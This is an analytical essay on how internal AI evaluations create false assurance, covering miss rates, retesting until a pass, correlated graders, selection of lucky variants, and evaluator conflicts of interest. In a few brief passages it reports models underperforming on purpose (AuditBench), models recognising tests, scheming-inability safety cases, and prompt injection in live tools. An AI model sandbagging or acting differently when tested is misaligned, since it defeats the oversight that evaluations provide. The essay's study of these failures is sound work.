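# How weak internal evaluation leads AI organisations to over-trust their own test results

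## What false assurance is and how a test result reaches a release decision

Companies that build AI systems, and companies that buy and deploy them, mostly do their own testing before release. Such a test is usually called an evaluation, which is a structured check of what a system can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. The version being tested is called a release candidate. If the results look good enough, someone in the company approves the release. Customers, managers and sometimes regulators then rely on that decision without having seen any of the test questions.

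False assurance is confidence in a system's safety or quality that exceeds what the evidence supports. Safety engineers worried about it before AI developers had to. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) searched the records of four accidents for safety checks that had left people confident but no better informed. People usually learn only afterwards whether a belief about safety was correct, so Rae and Alexander looked for a mismatch between confidence and knowledge. This mismatch can exist even when the system isn't faulty, and a lucky company can have it for years.

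### How it differs from a poor test and from fraud

False assurance is misplaced confidence in what a test has shown. It is distinct from a flaw in the test itself, but the two often occur together, as they did with the Boeing 787. In 2006 the battery supplier, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of the aircraft's lithium-ion battery. From that single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would neither spread nor start a fire. The safety assessment that followed put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours. Boeing and the US aviation regulator had both reviewed the analysis, and neither caught the problem.

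People can be badly misled by a sound test if they misinterpret the result, while a weak test misleads nobody if everyone who relies on it knows it's weak. On Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that blew out in 2010, the crew checked the well's cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe and watching whether it climbed back. The gauges worked, and they showed the pressure climbing, which meant that the seal had failed. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" and repeated the test on a different pipe. They accepted the steady reading there as a pass, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

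False assurance differs from fraud in that the people who make the decision believe the result themselves. A manager who buries a failing score knows about the failure and misleads only the audience. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because actions alone don't distinguish a reasonable person with a wrong belief from an unreasonable person with a right one. Rae and Alexander had to assume good faith to do their study, so some of the cases that look honest may not have been. False assurance is still harder to design against than fraud, since a rule against lying doesn't prevent it. Rae and Alexander also put checks that nobody carried out and dangers that people understood but did nothing about in separate categories.

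### One release candidate, five steps

An invented broadband company has an assistant that answers billing questions and can grant small refunds. The product owner, who is responsible for shipping the assistant and for its commercial success, has promised to launch it before the January price rise, when calls double. The evaluation team (the staff who design, run or interpret the tests) is two analysts, which is probably typical. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, describes assurance in ordinary business services as largely improvised. Someone at one mid-sized firm spoke of the need for "constant validation", which the firm had not yet turned into a system.

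To choose the tests, the analysts first pull 400 questions from last year's chat archive, because they want a set they can finish and grade. The product owner wants to know whether the assistant is ready, and nobody is asking how it fails. Each archive question is a single message from a customer who wrote in clear sentences, so no one in the set argues for six messages or pretends to be the account holder. Only 30 of the 400 questions concern refunds, which human agents used to handle by phone.

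*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers generally scope internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It is a position paper that relies more on argument than measurement, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes companies pressing their safety teams to narrow the scope of their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, had already recommended in its 2024 *Issue Brief* that the whole system be tested as well as the underlying model, under deliberate abuse as well as normal use.

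Then the analysts run the tests, and they want a clean run before the deadline. They test Monday's version, with the refund tool disconnected because connecting it would move real money. On Wednesday a developer rewrites the assistant's standing instructions, so the company is about to release a version it hasn't tested. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developers, makes the same objection at a much larger scale. It argues that results for one version don't carry over to the next unless someone controls and records the changes. It adds that without an independent check of the testing equipment, nobody can tell whether a result comes from the model or from a flaw in the equipment. GS Yuasa's testing equipment had such a flaw. The company scanned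 every battery it made for debris and wrinkled windings and rejected fewer than one in a hundred, but investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show either defect.

Interpretation comes third. The assistant gets 384 of 400 questions right, which is 96%. The analysts write two pages with caveats, which they would like someone to read, and the product owner, who wants a number, makes a slide out of them. Nobody has misreported anything. But of the 16 failures, 9 fall among the 30 refund questions, so the assistant is right on 70% of refunds and on about 98% of everything else. Once it is live and customers learn that it can pay them, suppose that a quarter of chats are about refunds. Expected accuracy is then

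0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 98.1% ≈ 91%.

At 20,000 chats a month, the slide implies 800 wrong answers, but the company should expect nearly 1,800. Even the second figure is uncertain, because the test included only thirty refund questions and the true failure rate on refunds could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The 96% was correct for the mix of questions tested, which the analysts had fixed at the start for convenience. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the slide's mistake "evaluation deception", meaning the treatment of results from a narrow test setting as evidence of broader safety. The name is a bit unfortunate, since the mistake doesn't require anyone to intend it.

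Fourth, somebody signs off, which means that a named person or body records a decision that the release may go ahead. Suppose the head of customer service does this. He wants shorter queues, he sees the slide in a meeting with a dozen other items, and he can't ask for the refund breakdown because he doesn't know it exists. A sign-off by the product owner would be worse, and would breach what auditors call separation of duties, the rule that whoever builds or profits from a thing may not also check and approve it. The decision can also go wrong when the people making it hear the doubts but give more weight to good numbers, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

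However, separating analysts from the person who signs off a decision means that information can be lost between them. An analyst who sits beside that person can at least show doubt directly. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, a team of engineers estimated the damage with a modelling tool that indicated danger. They believed the tool was conservative and judged the damage acceptable, but they were not at all sure. According to Rae and Alexander, most of the uncertainty had gone by the time the analysis reached the mission managers, who took it as confirmation of what they already thought.

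The last step, watching the system in use, falls to the support staff, who want fewer calls. Their dashboard counts a chat as resolved if the customer doesn't phone within a day, even if the customer has given up. Wrong refunds turn up months later in the finance department, where nobody connects them with a test. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) says that across the wider field, nearly all assurance effort goes into checkpoints before release, and there is little infrastructure for observing systems afterwards. Some failures can only appear after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers slipped malicious prompts into live generative AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. If no one passes the refund complaints back to the two analysts, the next release candidate will be tested on the same 400 questions.

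### Why organisations test their own systems

The broadband company would find it hard to hand all of its testing to someone else. An outside tester would need customers' chat logs, which are full of personal data, and a working connection to the refund system. They would also need to learn that "credit" means something different on tariffs sold before a certain year, which the company's analysts know because they used to answer the phones.

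The same costs are larger for companies that train the most capable models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, sets out what the body needs from a developer. The institute wants the version of the model that customers will get, another version not trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. It also wants regular technical talks with the company's own evaluators, including their internal results. So even a well-staffed outside evaluator relies on the developer's staff for much of what it knows.

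The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment can complement in-house testing but can't replace it, mainly because insiders know the system better. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the supporting facts seem right. Few people can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge, say, a biological weapons risk, and few organisations can do such work securely. Insiders still have blind spots. *The Watchtower Imperative* points out that internal red teams (staff who attack their own product to find its weaknesses) consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for the failures that people like them can imagine.

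In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as met in October, after a comparison between an automated attack system and several months of bounties. If that's right, an internal team with enough resources can outdo hundreds of outsiders at a well-defined task. But Anthropic also chose the goal and planned to assess the outcome in its own report, so the strength of this evidence depends partly on how reliable Anthropic's internal evaluation is.

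In-house teams have only a modest speed advantage in running the tests themselves. The AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its deepest takes several weeks. In-house teams need days for automated comparisons and up to a couple of weeks for harder questions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The outsider's extra time presumably goes on contracts, access and learning the system, and it comes at the worst time, between the model's completion and its launch. The Institute writes its experiments and draft reports before it gets the model, partly to reduce this delay.

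Secrecy is a burden for both the developer and the Institute. An unreleased model is worth a great deal to a competitor, and a test that draws out instructions for a weapon produces material that should be kept secure. The Institute gives separate code names to each major company and each pre-release exercise, and it limits access to named lists of staff. It also wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, because a developer who has seen the questions can train on them. Better technology should reduce this burden. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports academic agreement that secure testing facilities allow deeper outside scrutiny with limited loss of security. It also reports a gap between the facilities that are possible and those that exist.

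### How frontier developers arrange their assessments

Most large developers now have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Testing has two stages, and the Frontier Model Forum says internal teams carry out both. A capability assessment tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model crosses the framework's threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and a mitigation assessment checks whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

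At the capability stage, developers often start with the least demanding method, comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they have already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as laboratory technique. In the most demanding method, they simulate a large part of an attack from end to end, with and without the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model, and that some also separate the assessors from whoever makes the final decision.

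Anthropic has published its procedure in unusual detail. In its original framework, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops the unconditional form of that promise and relies more on risk reports, in which a developer argues, with evidence, how much risk its systems pose. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

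Under the policy, Anthropic's own experts draft the report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, then approves it with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board normally receives the report after they approve it. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers models above a high capability threshold and the public version leaves out a lot. In practice it has gone further. Amodei (2026), the chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with evaluators embedded among its staff.

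On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to run controls on their frontier models, have an internal team check that those controls work (close to what other industries call internal audit), bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them. Mascellino (2026) reported the next day in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump had told reporters the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

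## What a passed test proves when the tester wants it to pass

A company that relies on its own tests needs to know their miss rate, the probability that a test passes a system that has the fault the test should find. Nobody can tell the miss rate from a slide with a score of 96%, and the people who design the test can raise that rate without meaning to. The broadband company's analysts did so with their archive questions, because an assistant that gives in after six messages of argument would still pass them.

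### From a pass to a probability

Suppose a company builds 1,000 release candidates and 200 of them have a serious fault. The test has a miss rate of 10%, so it passes 20 of the 200 faulty candidates. It also passes 95% of the 800 sound ones, which is 760. Of the 780 candidates that pass, 20 are faulty, or about 2.6%.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates. If p is the share of candidates that are faulty, m is the miss rate and s is the share of sound candidates that pass, then

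P(faulty | pass) = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × s).

If the miss rate rises to 50% and nothing else changes, 100 faulty candidates pass along with the 760 sound ones, so 11.6% of the passed systems are faulty. A company that still believes the 2.6% figure is over-trusting its result by a factor of more than four, even if everyone involved is honest. At a miss rate of 95%, faulty and sound candidates pass equally often, so the chance that a passed system is faulty is still 20%, the same as before the test.

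The company would have trouble noticing that its test had gone from missing 10% of faulty candidates to missing 50%. The share of all candidates that pass rises only from 78% to 86%, and it would take roughly two hundred candidates to tell those rates apart reliably. A good record after release doesn't show that the test works either. If only 5% of candidates are faulty, the test that misses half of them produces releases that are 2.7% faulty, almost the same rate as the much better test produced with worse candidates. So a company with careful engineers can run a weak test for years, credit it for the good releases, and discover the mistake only when the engineers start building something they understand less well.

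The direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant faults and count how many the testers find. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testers to practise on, cites an exercise in which three of four teams found an objective that the organisers had trained into a model. That suggests a miss rate of 25%, which in the example would make 6.2% of passed systems faulty. But with only four teams, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. In another exercise that *AuditBench* cites, testers who could question the models but not look inside them had too little access to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose. The miss rate is probably higher for faults that nobody has thought of, which these exercises cannot plant.

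A product owner who wants a pass can make one more likely without falsifying anything, by favouring familiar questions or grading doubtful answers generously. Money can have the same effect. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat passed more plants that broke the limits when the plants chose and paid the auditors.

### Testing until something passes

If a candidate fails, the product owner can ask for another run. When the runs are independent and the company accepts the first pass it gets, the miss rate over k attempts is

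1 − (1 − m)^k.

Three attempts raise the miss rate from 10% to 27%. In the example, 54 faulty candidates and nearly all the sound ones then pass, so 6.3% of passed systems are faulty. With ten attempts, the miss rate is 65% and the share of faulty systems is 14%. The report of the final run looks the same as the report of a candidate that passed the first time.

Extra runs are useful if the failures count. A company that required a pass on all three runs would have a miss rate of 0.1%, but it would also reject about 14% of its sound candidates, which most product owners would find hard to accept.

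All of this assumes that a faulty system can fail a test and then pass it on a rerun. Language models often can, because they choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Each answer was judged a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs. For one of the models, a single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time.

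One request for harmful instructions got full help in 8 of the 20 runs. If runs are independent, a tester who tries that request once has a 60% chance of a clean result, meaning one without full help. A tester who is allowed three tries to get one clean result has a 94% chance of succeeding, while a tester who needs three in a row has a 22% chance.

The effect on a whole test is smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the unstable cases were borderline. Results were far less stable for requests for copyrighted text than for any other kind, and they hardly changed for requests about self-harm. Some of the changes came from the model that graded the answers. Random variation mostly averages out over hundreds of requests, so reruns help a product owner most when the pass rule is strict about a few critical questions or the score is just below the pass mark. They don't help with a fault that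 appears every time, or with one that the questions don't test for.

Drug manufacturers have had this problem for decades. Laboratories test each batch before release, and inspectors found that some firms repeated a failed test until they got a pass, then ignored the failure. The US FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this "testing into compliance" and "unscientific". It recommends that firms set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and often have a second analyst do them. If nobody can find a laboratory error, the first failure stands, and whoever decides whether to release the batch should see every result.

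The FDA also warns against averaging a failure away. If the minimum is 90%, results of 89%, 90% and 91% average to a pass, but the later two tend to confirm that the first was right. The guidance does allow exceptions. In one of its examples, a batch scores 89.5% and then close to 99% on all seven retests, and the FDA accepts that a firm might release it after a full investigation finds nothing wrong. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, calls testing into compliance the most significant abuse of statistics in this area, but also argues that a 1993 lawsuit against Barr Laboratories and the FDA's response to it turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

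AI developers usually change the system between attempts, which further complicates retesting. A real repair justifies a new test. But if a developer tunes the system on the questions it failed, a pass mostly shows that it can now answer those questions. To show more, the developer would need a second set of questions that nobody tuned on.

### A second reviewer with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer could lower the miss rate. If the second reviewer also misses 10% of faulty systems, independently of the first, both reviewers will pass 2 of the 200 faulty candidates and 722 of the sound ones. About 0.3% of the approved systems will then be faulty, down from 2.6%.

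If the second reviewer misses exactly the faults the first one missed, the same 20 faulty candidates get through and the figure stays at 2.6%. In general, the combined miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the second reviewer misses a fault *given that the first one has*. A second reviewer who catches half of what the first one missed would bring the figure to about 1.4%, still five times the figure for independent reviewers. On paper, all three companies have two reviewers with 10% miss rates.

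The company's and the regulator's reviews of Boeing's battery analysis are an example of the bad case. AI companies face a new version of it because they increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

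This matters for grading because a model that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, since a grader can't reliably mark an answer as correct when it gets the question wrong itself. A company that grades its new model with last year's model may therefore underestimate the new model's overall accuracy and still miss the faults the two models share.

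Switching to a different kind of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models. It found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and that combining the two kinds brought only small gains. The graders in that study tended to be harsher than human raters, so their shared errors wouldn't have produced false assurance. Whether shared errors are harsh or lenient depends on the task, but a second grader that makes the same error can't correct it.

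A company also can't find shared blind spots by checking how often its reviewers agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating error from agreement usually assume errors are independent, and that they break down when models consistently share a mistake, because the models then don't contradict each other. Similarly, a manager can't tell from two reviewers' agreement whether they are both right or both wrong. Planted faults would work here too, if the company records which reviewer found which fault.

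### Picking the best of many scores

Near the end of development, a company often has several variants of a model, each trained a little differently, and it tends to release the one with the best score. Part of any score is luck. If a model is right 90% of the time in the long run, its score on a 400-question test will vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points because of which questions came up.

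If ten variants are equally good and their luck is independent, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, according to a standard statistical table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*. That is about 2.3 points here, so the winner scores 92.3% on average, though its true score is 90%, like the rest. If the bar for release is 92%, a single variant has about a one in ten chance of clearing it by luck, but the chance that at least one of the ten will clear it is about 65%.

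Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem for business decisions in general: whoever takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. With three equally good options the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options really differ, because then the best one usually wins on merit. In a correction the following year, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.54 standard deviations when each option is one standard deviation better than the next, and at only 0.07 when the gap is three. (They had first published 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, because of a mistake in their simulation.)

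Variants that answer the same 400 questions have partly correlated errors, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for ten variants falls from 1.54 standard deviations to about 1.1.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) measured the inflation on real leaderboards, where different companies' systems compete. The researchers redrew the set of questions thousands of times and recorded how much the winner's score in each redraw exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the two leaders were tied at 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points or so was luck. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

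Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret doesn't remove this kind of inflation, because it comes from chance. Halving it takes about four times as many questions. An easier remedy is to choose the winner on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that rates models by having people type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some providers could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the conference version of the paper, one of them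 then appeared publicly in second place.

Singh and colleagues also tried this. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two variants that had both done well in their own tests received 1059 and 1097. They found larger gains in simulations but report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of contests. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

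The operator, now called Arena, disputed most of it. It replied that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise, and that a policy published in March 2024 let any provider test as many variants as capacity allowed. It estimated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the simulation did not separate luck from real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

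The reply about overlapping margins doesn't answer the main complaint, because a provider that picks the highest of many ratings benefits from ordinary noise. The objection to the simulation is stronger. If the margins of about 21 points on the identical copies are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 21 points too high. That is well below the simulated figures, and more votes would reduce it further. The operator is also right that new votes correct the rating over time. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rating of a privately tested model stays marked as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release, though providers may still test several variants in private.

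A company's internal test usually doesn't correct for a lucky score, because the questions stay the same after launch and the winning variant's score stays on record. Real differences between variants can also mislead if the test rewards something other than what customers need. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operator's statement that the Llama 4 model listed there was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer.

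### Persuading a board with true results

In the cases above, somebody hid a failure or misunderstood a number. But an evaluator who reports everything truthfully can still greatly influence a decision by choosing how the test is designed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction from a perfectly rational judge. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the full outcome. The same numbers apply if the prosecutor is a product owner and the judge is a board.

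Suppose that 30% of release candidates are sound and that the board approves a release if it thinks the candidate is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without a test, the board rejects everything, and with a perfect test it approves only the 30% that are sound. A product owner who wants as many approvals as possible does best with a test that passes, out of every 100 candidates, all 30 sound ones and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A candidate that passes is then 50% likely to be sound, which is just enough for the board to approve it. The board therefore approves 60% of candidates, even though it knows that 70% are unsound.

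No sound candidate ever fails this test, so every rejection is justified. A company could review its rejections and conclude that the test was excellent, because the test's only errors are unsound candidates that pass.

This board knows how and why the product owner designed the test, and it correctly believes that each candidate it approves has a one in two chance of a fault. Even so, it gains nothing from the test. If it rejected all 100 candidates, it would be right about 70 of them. With the test, it correctly approves 30 sound candidates and correctly rejects 40 unsound ones, which is also 70.

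A board that knows how the test was designed can protect itself by requiring a higher probability that a candidate is sound before approving it. The highest approval rate the product owner can achieve is the share of sound candidates divided by this required probability, so raising the requirement from 50% to 80% lowers that rate from 60% to 37.5%. Even to reach 37.5%, the product owner has to design a test that passes far fewer unsound candidates.

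The board over-trusts a pass only if it is also wrong about the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the board sees the test's design and that the product owner can't conceal a result. Either assumption can fail in real companies. The head of customer service who approved the broadband assistant had never seen the list of questions, and a board that hears only about the final run can't allow for the earlier ones. Suppose the board thinks the miss rate is 10% when it is really three in seven, or 43%. After a pass, it will believe the candidate is 81% likely to be sound, when the true probability is still 50%. The higher threshold of 80% no longer protects the board, and the product owner again wins approval 60% of the time.

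## Evaluators who are appointed, managed or paid by those they evaluate

A board that wants to know a test's true miss rate usually has to ask the people who ran the test. Suppose the two analysts who ran it at the broadband company work for the product owner, who sets their budget, writes their annual reviews and decides which systems they can use. Even if the product owner is honest and never asks for a passing result, the findings that reach the board can be milder than what the analysts saw.

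### How a reporting line changes a finding

The product owner's control over the budget and data can limit an evaluation before any test runs. The analysts want a copy of the payment system so that they can test refunds safely, but making one would take a developer two weeks. The developer is busy with the launch, so the product owner postpones the copy until spring. The product owner's staff also hold the records of a small trial with real customers, and they send the analysts a batch of typical conversations. An analyst who caused a delay last time may wait longer for the next batch.

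Promotion works more slowly. Everyone notices when an analyst delays a launch, but few people will trace a wrong refund back to an analyst a year later. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe the same imbalance among accountants who audit companies. An auditor who objects disappoints the client at once, while the penalty for going along is uncertain and far off. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large accounting firm can survive losing a client, but the career of the partner in charge may depend on that one account. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that this lowers audit quality.

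Rewording can also weaken a finding before it reaches the board. The analysts' first draft reads "The assistant gets 30% of refund questions wrong and shouldn't handle refunds." The product owner reasonably asks whether thirty questions are enough to support that. The second draft reads "Refund accuracy was lower, based on a small sample", and the slide reads "Refunds: monitor after launch." All three are defensible, but only the first would make a board stop. If concerns must go through three people and each passes on 80% of what they hear, only about half reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

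After a few of these exchanges, the analysts know which concerns are worth writing down. They mention the others only over lunch, so anyone who checks the file later will think the team had few doubts. The file will look better than one from a team that recorded its disagreements.

The analysts may also come to share the product owner's view. According to the research on accountability that Moore and colleagues review, people who must justify themselves to someone whose opinion they know tend to move towards that opinion before they decide and collect reasons for it afterwards. They can do both without being aware of it. The shift can build up over several years. In the review's example, an auditor lets a borderline practice through in the first year and something slightly worse in the second, to stay consistent. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting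 the first two mistakes, and by the fourth is helping the client to hide it. This is an unproven hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But an evaluation team that accepted a known gap in its tests for the last release has a similar reason to accept it again.

### Sincere bias among auditors

When the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, held hearings on auditors in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption. The accounting industry replied that no such evidence existed for a single audit. But if auditors sincerely believe their biased judgements, they would leave no such evidence. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that bias mostly enters while auditors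 are forming a judgement, whereas people usually assume that auditors first judge fairly and then decide whether to report what they concluded.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on 139 working auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

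Eight percentage points is a modest difference, but the auditors had no real client, fee or boss. They were also on their guard, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. The practical effect depends on how much of the evidence is ambiguous. If 40 of the broadband assistant's 400 answers were doubtful, the same change in leniency would add about three passes, raising the pass rate on the slide by less than one percentage point. The same leniency would matter much more when judging whether a model's odd behaviour in a test counts as deception, where almost everything is open to interpretation.

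Two further experiments used members of the public, who advised either the buyer or the seller of a company on its price. Each adviser then gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see, with a bonus for coming close to a panel of eight professors' valuation of $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When the experimenters asked how far their roles had swayed them, the two groups admitted to about $1 million of that gap.

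The advisers' private valuations did not differ significantly according to whether they received a flat fee, a share of the gains or the hope of future business. In the second experiment all advisers received a flat fee, and a gap of about $5 million remained whether or not they had met their clients. A flat fee therefore clearly wasn't enough to make them neutral. However, each experiment had 56 advisers spread over six groups, so a moderate effect of pay or friendship could easily have gone unnoticed.

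Older experiments used a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants took the part of plaintiff or defendant, read the same file and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much more than defendants did. Neither paying participants for accurate predictions nor having them write an essay for the other side reduced this bias. Participants who were taught about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank substantially when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this work, traces the bias to the selective way people evaluate information.

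Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested another change to the procedure that worked. They asked about half of 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before making a prediction. The two sides' predictions differed by about $4,700 on average in these pairs, compared with $21,800 in the others, and 96% of these pairs settled out of court, compared with 65% of the others. Bazerman and Lowenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, advised the Securities and Exchange Commission to "Forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions" and to remove the conflict of interest itself. They seem right about lectures, but a well-chosen procedure can apparently help somewhat even if the conflict remains. An evaluation team could grade answers without knowing which candidate they came from, or write down how a good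 result might mislead before anyone discusses the launch.

The 2006 review proposes five changes for accountants. Auditors would only do audits. They would serve a fixed term during which the client couldn't dismiss them, and then another firm would take over. They couldn't take jobs with the companies they audit. The board's audit committee would appoint them, and they would make their own assessments instead of approving the client's. The last change rests on evidence that people endorse someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. In the later experiment with real auditors, however, working out their own figures before judging the company's, rather than after, made no significant difference.

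Nelson, a critic of these proposals, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable, because studies have produced conflicting results on whether high consulting fees bias auditors and whether forcing companies to change audit firms improves audits or makes them worse.

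### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that evaluators' terms of employment can change their findings comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it for two years with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to withdraw the firm's licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest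 audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they hadn't taken.

The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
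2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Technicians from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

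Late in the second year, technicians also repeated readings at some of the plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the technicians found that 59% did. For these particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the technicians' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the reformed plants, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

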